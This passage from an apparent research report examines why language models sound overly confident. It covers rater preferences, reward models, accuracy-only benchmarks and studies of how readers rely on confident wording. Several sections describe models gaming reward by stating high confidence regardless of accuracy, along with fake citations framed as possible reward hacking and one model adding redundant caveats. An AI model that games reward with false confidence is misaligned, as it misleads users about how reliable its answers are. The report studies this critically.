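| Seven-step scale | +26.8 points | +22.2 points |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". They inserted all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. The bias therefore depends on where an answer appears in the conversation, even when the model didn't produce it.

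Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared in the assistant's message, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. The researchers suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. But the prompts also differed slightly. The percentage question, for example, used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which may explain some of the gap. The bias also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without answer options, though it was usually smaller there.

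An ordinary chatbot answer always appears in the assistant's turn, so this bias could make a model less likely to qualify what it has just written. The bias explains less well why hedges like "I think it's" are absent, since they come before the answer. The experiments did not measure unprompted hedging, so they test neither point.

### Raters prefer plain statements

RLHF starts with people's choices between answers, and these choices may already favor some kinds of wording. Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets of such choices, including one on summaries from OpenAI and one on helpful and harmless answers from Anthropic. They counted how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained hedges or boosters:

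| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and boosters were both more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with boosters. They chose texts with hedges 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with boosters. So raters disliked expressions of doubt, but they did not prefer expressions of certainty to plain statements. This fits the default better than a preference for boosters would, because most answers given without persona or style instructions are plain statements and very few contain boosters.

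The bias is small, though. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so without any bias, half of the hedged texts would be chosen. The actual share was 4.47 / (4.47 + 5.02), or about 47%. For texts with boosters, it was about 48%.

A model probably hedges more when it knows less, so raters may have rejected hedged answers because they were less accurate or less useful, not because they were hedged. A better test would show raters two versions of an answer that differ only in the hedge. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, according to its title, so some of its choices may not come from people.

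### How a reward model passes the bias on

A reward model gives each answer a score. Developers usually train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Mauritania and a confidence rating, and a model writes one of two answers:

- Answer A is "It's Nouadhibou. Confidence: 9."
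- Answer B is "It's Nouadhibou. Confidence: 2."

Suppose answers A and B both name the same wrong city when the correct one is Nouakchott. A sounds confident, while B at least warns the reader that it may be wrong. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, those scores imply that people would prefer A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like A more common. The same would happen if both answers named Nouakchott, because the difference in score comes from how confident they sound, not from the city they share. The model can therefore earn a higher score by always stating high confidence, even when its answer is likely to be wrong.

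In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether real reward models have this bias. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and attached random confidence ratings. When two answers were identical except for the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher rating, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer a high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without ratings.

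The prompt had asked for these numerical ratings. Zhou and colleagues instead tested wording, using an open reward model trained on the four datasets they had examined. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening such as "I think it's". The model scored plain openings 4.03 on average, openings with boosters 0.82, and openings with hedges −1.86.

By the formula above, a gap of 5.89 between the scores of plain and hedged openings would mean people prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference was much weaker. The reward model may have amplified a slight bias in its training data, which would help explain how such a small preference could have a large effect. But the openings didn't name a city, and scores for such fragments may not apply to complete answers.

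#### Does the bias reach the trained model?

Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after this training to check whether they learn the reward model's bias. On a set of common-sense questions, the models gave a range of confidence ratings before the training and mostly high ones after it.

The results of their own training runs are less clear. They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse, but when Llama 3 8B answered without writing out its reasoning, its calibration error fell on four of the six test sets after this training. For Mistral 7B, the error rose on five of the six, but never by more than 2 percentage points.

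Llama's growing accuracy explains its surprising result. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the two gives its average confidence. On one set of science questions, Llama's error fell by 2.5 points while its accuracy rose by 3.8, which implies that its confidence rose by about 1.3 points. The same calculation gives an increase of less than 2 points on each of the six sets.

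Before reinforcement learning, this Llama model was already extremely overconfident on a set of mathematics problems. It got 12% of them right, and its calibration error of 0.86 implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. Reinforcement learning had almost no room to make that worse, so most of the overconfidence in this case must have come from an earlier stage, perhaps from example answers that always sounded sure.

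### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also judge models by their scores on benchmarks, which typically count only right answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models guessing. Under such a test, a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

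"I don't know": 0

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003, so a model that guesses on thousands of such questions will earn some points that a model that abstains won't.

Penalties for wrong answers, like those in RiskEval, would make some guesses not worth the risk. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though perhaps less than for a fair answer with some false details. SWE-bench, one of the nine, checks whether a model's code passes a set of tests, so an agent that admits it couldn't fix a bug scores no better than one that submits a useless change.

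Benchmarks can affect a model even if it never trains on them, because developers use the scores to choose between training methods, datasets and versions. In a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how this could lead a developer to reject an improvement. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions, first normally and then with a check. For the check, the model answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. These are approximate shares of all questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

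| Model | Right | Right with the check | Wrong | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the check would have improved every score. The experiment shows the incentive but not how often developers have followed it.

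Models' guessing depends at least partly on what training rewards. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models got some credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

#### What the argument leaves out

Under accuracy grading, a model gets no credit for declining to answer, but it can hedge without losing credit. If the grader checks only the city, "I think it's Nouakchott" scores the same as "It's Nouakchott". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they sort responses only into right, wrong and abstaining, which leaves out phrases like "I would guess". Their argument can therefore explain why a model answers when it doesn't know the answer, but not why it leaves out the hedge.

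If benchmarks reward an answer to every question and raters prefer answers without hedges, a model could learn to guess and to state its guesses plainly. The five open models in Sadi and colleagues' study behaved roughly this way. No study has yet tested the two causes together.

A model may give a false answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't measure them separately. It tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply to each would be different. The paper presents this as a complement to the argument about incentives, not a correction.

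*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a stronger objection, which blames the design of language models. It argues that a model has no built-in way to detect that information is missing or false, so better incentives can't make it abstain with perfect precision. In the supporting experiments, an external system called an Oracle decided when the model could answer, and none of the answers it allowed were false.

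This shows that an external check can work very well, but it provides little evidence about what incentives can do without one. A reliable enough check would remove the false answers of almost any system. Kalai and colleagues claim that different grading would reduce guessing, which doesn't require perfect precision. Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that models have some internal signal of when to abstain.

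The two sides also use "inevitable" differently. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-calibrated base model will make errors, but note that a program could avoid them by answering only the questions covered by a small database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. They can, but a model that abstained whenever it might be wrong would be of little use.

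### Assertiveness inside a model

If training teaches a model to sound sure, it should leave some trace in the model's activations. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) looked for a trace of assertiveness in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. They trained the model to predict people's assertiveness ratings for 645 texts, then compared its activations for texts with high and low ratings. The activations differed most clearly in the fifth and sixth of the model's 16 layers.

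The most assertive texts fell into two groups. Based on summaries by ChatGPT, the researchers labeled one group "emotional" and the other, which relied on evidence, statistics and facts, "logical". They then removed the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to each group. Removing the emotional direction made the model's predictions worse for many kinds of text, while removing the logical direction made them worse mainly for the logical texts.

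This suggests that assertiveness has more than one component inside the model. Training that makes answers less emphatic could therefore leave them sounding just as precise and evidence-based. Classifiers trained on the same kind of ratings may also combine these qualities into one score, so a higher assertiveness score could reflect more heated language or more statistics.

The study provides much less evidence about where the default comes from. Only 25 texts counted as highly assertive, which is very few to divide into two groups. The researchers had also trained the model to rate assertiveness, which may have created the pattern they found. Most importantly, they measured how the model scored other people's texts, so it is still unknown whether the same directions affect how sure its own answers sound.

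### Can the same causes make a model cautious?

The raters' preferences that Zhou and colleagues found can't easily explain why GPT-6 Astra adds so many qualifications to papers before peer review, because more training on such preferences should lead to fewer hedges. But the general mechanism can also increase hedging. In the two-answer example, a reward model that scored B higher would teach the language model to report low confidence every time, even when it was right.

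Some graders prefer caution, including the AI reviewers in Liao and colleagues' study. If OpenAI used a similar reviewer to score revisions during training, Astra could have learned to add qualifications whether or not the paper needed them. That would fit the finding that most of the qualifications were redundant, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way.

Training on tasks that involve checking or criticizing claims seems a more plausible explanation than a general change in raters' taste. Astra added qualifications mainly when the prompt called for such a check, and added almost none when the prompt asked only for polishing. A general change in taste should have made it more cautious in most kinds of writing.

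Incentives could also explain why some newer models decline more questions. On the factual questions in Kalai and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a slightly lower accuracy score doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a model.

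Researchers would need versions of the same model saved after each stage of training to find out which stage makes it bolder or more cautious. They could give every version the same ordinary questions and drafts, without mentioning certainty, and count the hedges in each version's right and wrong answers. Researchers can do some of this with open models, but only OpenAI has the earlier versions of GPT-6 Astra.

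## How readers respond to unprompted confidence

Zhou and colleagues found in an experiment that readers rely on plain statements about as readily as on boosted ones. They asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about little-known capital cities, such as Palau's. Under each question, they saw the opening of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's...", without the name of a city. They could rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

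Players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening contained a booster or was plain. When it contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They differed most in whether they relied on Marvin when the opening fell between a hedge and a booster.

The openings named no city, so the players had to rely on the wording alone. This isolates the effect of wording but probably exaggerates it, since people who read a complete answer can compare it with what they already know. Still, default answers rarely contain hedges, so readers who can't judge the content are likely to treat most of them as certain.

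The players' choices measure reliance. Trust is a reader's opinion of the system, such as a rating of how reliable it is. Calibration applies to readers as well as models, because readers also estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Reliance, trust and calibration can vary independently. A person may have little trust in a chatbot but follow its advice because they have nothing better. Someone who relies on every answer makes no mistakes if all the answers are right.

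### A game with early errors

Zhou and colleagues also had people play 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback after each round. Players gained 1 point for relying on Marvin when he was right, lost 1 point for relying on him when he was wrong, and scored 0 for looking up the answer. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on him would score 0 points overall, the same as never relying on him. To score well, players had to use his wording to decide when to rely on him. Three groups of 25 new players each saw a different version of Marvin.

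In one version, every boosted answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong. Players learned this quickly. In the early rounds, they relied on 94% of boosted answers and 7% of hedged ones. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of boosted answers and about 1% of hedged ones.

In the overconfident version, five boosted answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong, and the wording was a perfect guide in the other 30. In the underconfident version, five of the early answers were hedged but right. These are the shares of good decisions:

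| Version of Marvin | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident at first | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident at first | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered almost completely from the needless hedges but not from the confident errors. For comparison, players made good decisions 97% of the time with the version of Marvin whose wording was always a perfect guide.

Zhou and colleagues describe players' early reliance on the overconfident Marvin as excessive, because players relied on 81% of his boosted answers and only 66% of those answers were right. But under the game's scoring, relying on a boosted answer still gained a player 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, so a player who couldn't tell which ones were wrong should have relied on all of them.

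False confidence also seems to have caused the later losses more by making players doubt correct answers than by making them accept wrong ones. Players relied on only 9% of the overconfident Marvin's hedged answers, so most of their mistakes in the last 30 rounds were probably looking up confident answers that were correct.

With 25 people per version, the percentages are rough. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones. This may have removed attentive people who ignored the wording, which would make readers look more responsive to it than they are.

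### The same readers in two languages

Rathi and colleagues extended this work to other languages. They first measured how often boosted answers were wrong when three models took a multiple-choice exam. The prompts elicited the boosters, so these error rates don't describe unprompted confidence. The last row shows how often bilingual readers relied on boosted openings in a separate trivia task:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
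|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: boosted answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: boosted answers that were wrong | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: boosted answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Readers relied on boosted openings | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

In Mandarin, the fifth language, 18% of GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong. The models produced too few Mandarin hedges for a test with readers.

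Much of the difference between languages reflects how well the models did on the exam. Llama 3.1 8B got only 23% of the German questions right, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Its German answers with boosters were right at the same rate, so the boosters gave readers no information. GPT-4o's boosters were somewhat useful in English, where it got 81% of all questions right and 89% of those it answered with a booster.

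For the reader test, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the opening of an answer. Since the same people read both languages, differences between groups can't explain the results.

Readers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues had expected something like this, because hedges are so common in Japanese that they are weaker evidence of how sure the speaker is. But readers also relied more on boosted answers in Japanese, which doesn't fit this explanation as well. That result is also hard to reconcile with Terranova and colleagues' finding that Japanese speakers interpret even the most certain phrases in their language as expressing relatively little certainty. Perhaps the readers were willing to act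 on a lower probability in Japanese, but neither study tested this.

Rathi and colleagues multiply the two kinds of percentages to estimate how often a reader would rely on a boosted answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives about 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. The estimate leaves out how often a model uses boosters. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's answers contained a hedge, so the higher figure doesn't prove that Japanese readers would be misled more often overall.

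The readers' reliance on English boosters, at 66%, was also well below the 90% that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies used different phrases and participants, so neither figure should be treated as a constant.

### What readers think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), readers saw complete explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, which makes it possible to measure their calibration. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

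In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations. The prompt asked the model to explain its answer but didn't mention certainty, so their confidence was unprompted. A typical explanation for a physics question began "The answer is [A] Velocity" and then gave reasons.

Readers generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but most of that information didn't reach the readers. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the answers.

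Readers' overestimation of the models' accuracy may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on this set even if its wording had been perfect. The choice of questions can't easily explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

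#### Longer answers seem more reliable

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in wording and length. Each began with a phrase like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, about nine words long, gave only the phrase and the answer.

Readers' estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", so they understood the phrases. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, but long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the nine-word versions). A default answer several paragraphs long may therefore persuade readers by its length alone.

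#### Better estimates, but no better decisions

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

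The readers' own answers didn't improve. In the multiple-choice tests, readers also answered each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better answer. The readers had only their own knowledge and the explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a doubtful reader can look things up.

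*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. They rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7, compared with between 5.5 and 5.7 when the AI's certainty was low. The difference was small but reliable. Whether the AI's advice was correct affected their confidence even less.

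### Confidence labels and conversational style

The largest experiment on confidence indicators found only small effects on trust. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, physics or medicine. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. In the gardening example, the confident wording was "Plant experts agree", while the cautious wording included advice to double-check.

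Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence indicator averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator therefore changed the ratings as much as correctness did, though neither changed them much. One of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

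The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, but correctness had a large one. Trust rose by about 0.5 points on the same five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by about 1.4 when it was wrong.

Trust fell further when participants had seen a high-confidence indicator, which Warren and colleagues interpret as a penalty for confident errors. But these participants tended to start with more trust, so it had further to fall, and they didn't necessarily end up with less trust than participants who had seen a low-confidence indicator.

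One reason for the small effects may be that people interpret "confidence" differently. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One believed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so a confidence label would give her a reason to skip the check it was meant to encourage.

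Trust can also depend on features of an answer that have little to do with certainty. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a chatbot a health question. The chatbot gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style, and people trusted the more conversational version more. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

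Liao and Sundar explain the effect with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style makes people less likely to assume this. The experiment varied conversational style, not hedging, so it isn't evidence that confident wording increases trust. But adding hedges to a friendly chatbot may not remove the misplaced trust that comes from its conversational style.

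Overall, the experiments show clearer effects of wording on reliance and on readers' estimates of accuracy than on trust. This is probably partly because the tasks differed. Zhou and colleagues' players had only the wording to go on and had to make a choice each time, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants read a single complete answer and had no decision to make. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected both trust and reliance, though the results depended heavily on the exact phrasing.

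### Wrong advice instead of "I don't know"

Access to an AI's answers can almost stop people from admitting they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any question. Some could see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In the last four experiments, the advice came from a fixed set of the model's recorded answers.

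The figures below are for participants who earned no money for accuracy. The researchers didn't report accuracy for the first two experiments:

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: recorded advice on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
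| 3: recorded advice on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4: recorded advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The largest of the five drops in "I don't know" or similar responses, from 44% to 3%, came from an experiment with 310 people. In the others, the share of these responses started lower and also fell to a few percent once advice was available.

People gave more answers with the AI but fewer right ones, so some must have given up a correct answer for the model's wrong one, not just used the advice to fill gaps in their knowledge. Their accuracy of 7–11% is roughly what they would have achieved by copying the advice. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a mostly white uniform and a green turtle, are arguably right under the researchers' answer key.

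#### Tone was not varied

These results can't show how much the wording mattered, because Marcoccia and colleagues didn't vary it. The recorded answers were nearly all plain statements, such as that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* "wears blue uniforms". The closest thing to a hedge was the word "typically" in an answer about the animal on the bow of a pirate ship. The instruction to answer briefly may have removed other hedges.

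A version of the study with hedged advice would show whether people say "I don't know" more often when the model sounds unsure. But the measure would miss participants who repeated the model's guess with less certainty, because the researchers counted tentative replies such as "green?" as answers.

#### A mistake in the estimate

The second experiment also asked participants how confident they were in their answers, from 0 to 100. Without AI, their confidence averaged 30, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, it averaged 76, but they got only 10% right. Participants were quite well calibrated without AI, but access to its wrong advice made them overconfident by about 66 points.

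Financial incentives didn't fix this. Other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Those with access to AI asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%, but they still declined only 2% of the time, and their confidence averaged 74.

With these payments, answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A participant who believed that this chance was 74% had good reason to answer, but that estimate was badly wrong.

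The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show how people respond to unexpected errors, but can't establish that people rely on AI too much in general. The researchers argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the model was almost always wrong. But participants couldn't have known that the questions had been picked because the model gets them wrong. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on one of the six questions but often got the others right. Someone used to such models might reasonably have expected good advice here too.

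### Whether readers adapt

A default tone that is too confident might do only temporary harm if readers learned from a chatbot's errors. The best evidence on this comes from the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the third, 420 students answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then got an AI's advice on five of them and could change their answers.

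On the first four of these questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth was a question that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and this time the AI always recommended the wrong answer. Some students discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, whose instructions were to be as persuasive as possible. Others saw only a plain statement, "The correct answer is:", followed by one of the options. These are the shares of students who gave up their correct answer:

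| Form of the advice | AI's earlier advice | Students who got feedback | Students who got no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Plain statement | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Plain statement | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on an AI that had been wrong. When students got no feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, whether the advice was a conversation or a plain statement.

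The plain statements persuaded only 17% of students overall, far below the 90% reliance that Zhou and colleagues found. The players in Zhou's study knew almost nothing about the answers, while the students were nearly sure of theirs. Plain statements therefore seem much less persuasive to readers who already have a firm opinion, but most people use chatbots for questions on which they don't have one.

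#### The case that they do

Feedback had a large effect within four questions. In the first experiment, which also gave feedback, the share of disagreeing students whom the consistently wrong AI persuaded fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. For the consistently right AI, the share rose from 80% to 95%.

Players in Zhou and colleagues' study learned to use Marvin's wording within about 20 rounds. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the confidence indicators faded once participants knew whether the answer was right. Participants in both studies found out the correct answer immediately and with certainty.

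People can also get feedback by checking answers themselves. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they checked at least some answers, though only 14 people said they always did. The chatbot in Liao and Sundar's experiment gave some people a button for checking its claims, and nearly half of them clicked it. Trust fell only among those who did, and a small warning icon wasn't enough to lower it. Where clicking was voluntary, those who clicked may already have been more suspicious, so the button may explain only part of the drop in trust.

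#### The case that they don't

Readers often adjust their trust too little even when they see every error. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row, with feedback each time, still persuaded 61% of students on a final question where they were unsure of their answer. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded 89% and the consistently right one 90%.

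Students in the second experiment rated the consistently wrong AI as making more errors than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Researchers who only surveyed trust could therefore conclude that people had become more careful, even though their behavior hadn't changed.

Students relied heavily on the AI from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build as it proved reliable. The students' reliance fell only when they saw errors. Readers can thus rely on an AI that sounds sure before they have evidence that it is reliable. In a fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

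Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar results from Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after errors. Neither payments for accuracy nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

#### When adaptation is likely

These findings are compatible because readers adapt to errors they can see, but in ordinary use they see few of them. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so mistakes are hard for them to notice. The results of career or diet advice may take years to appear, and it is hard to tell whether the advice caused them. Many historical or political questions may never have a clear answer.

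Readers should therefore adapt best where they soon find out whether the chatbot was right. A programmer who runs faulty code gets an error message within seconds, while someone who takes a useless supplement may never find out that the chatbot was wrong.

The students in these experiments came from psychology courses at one university, and GPT-4.5 was allowed to make things up. An ordinary chatbot doesn't try to persuade people of a wrong answer, so it would probably be less persuasive. But its errors are scattered among many correct answers, which makes them harder to notice than four wrong answers in a row.

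Adapting to a chatbot's record is also an imprecise remedy, because it makes readers less likely to rely on the chatbot in general but doesn't tell them which answers are wrong. After the overconfident Marvin's early errors, players probably rejected correct answers even though his wording had become completely reliable. Real chatbots' accuracy has improved quickly, so someone who learned to distrust a model in 2023 may now reject good answers from its successors, particularly if the new models sound the same.

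## Ways to change the default, and their costs

Readers often can't correct for a chatbot's tone because they see too few of its errors. Developers and researchers have therefore tried to change the tone with instructions, a second system that edits the answers, and further training. Adding hedges is easy, but attaching them to the doubtful answers is much harder.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

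OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behavior, recommends that models generally express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. They should do so more explicitly when they are less sure or when a wrong answer could do more harm. OpenAI prefers everyday phrases like "I think" to percentages, unless someone asks for numbers. Models should also round doubtful figures. For example, a model may answer that "over 100" species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not that 127 did.

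OpenAI also treats needless doubt as a fault. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should give the reported reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them, rather than just reply that it is hard to say.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning.

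In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. In this report's terms, the first requirement is calibration and the second is faithfulness. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone.

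The two companies' rules could lead to different answers. Suppose a model is 80% confident about a piece of trivia that won't affect anything the user does. OpenAI's rule of thumb would let it leave out the hedge. Anthropic's rule seems to require one, although Claude only has to acknowledge uncertainty "when relevant", so it might be able to leave out the hedge too.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are:

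plain statement: 4p

hedged answer: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

no answer: 2

When the probability p that an answer is correct is above 50%, stating it plainly has the highest expected score, and when p is below 50%, not answering does, so hedging is never the best choice. But if a confident error scores −4 instead of 0, the plain statement's expected score becomes 8p − 4, and hedging is best when p is between 50% and about 83%. How often a model should hedge therefore depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one, which the ranking doesn't specify.

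Published rules are also weak evidence of how models behave. The web version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* includes a warning that Claude may not always live up to it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's test of how well several models follow its Model Spec. Another OpenAI model graded overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test had 596 prompts for 225 parts of the Spec, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to show how well the models follow the advice on uncertainty.

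### Asking the model to hedge

The simplest method is to tell the model to express uncertainty. *MetaFaith* includes tests of such requests in a study of 16 models and ten sets of questions. A plain request made the models only slightly more faithful. Worked examples helped more, but still not enough. Some methods for matching confidence to accuracy made the models less faithful.

A plain request can add many hedges and still achieve little if the model spreads them evenly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and words every answer as a plain statement, which readers score at 0.9. One instruction makes it add a mild hedge to every answer, which lowers each score to 0.7. A better instruction makes it add a stronger hedge, scored at 0.4, to 40 doubtful answers, of which 24 are wrong. The last column shows how many errors a reader would find by checking 40 answers, starting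 with the ones that sound least sure:

| Wording | Average expressed confidence | AUROC | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain | 0.90 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Mild hedge on every answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Strong hedge on 40 doubtful answers | 0.70 | 0.79 | 24 |

Both instructions lower the model's average confidence to 0.70, which matches its accuracy. But if every answer contains the same hedge, a reader who checks 40 answers has to pick them at random and will find about 12 of the 30 errors. If the model hedges selectively, the reader can find about 24 errors by checking the same number of answers.

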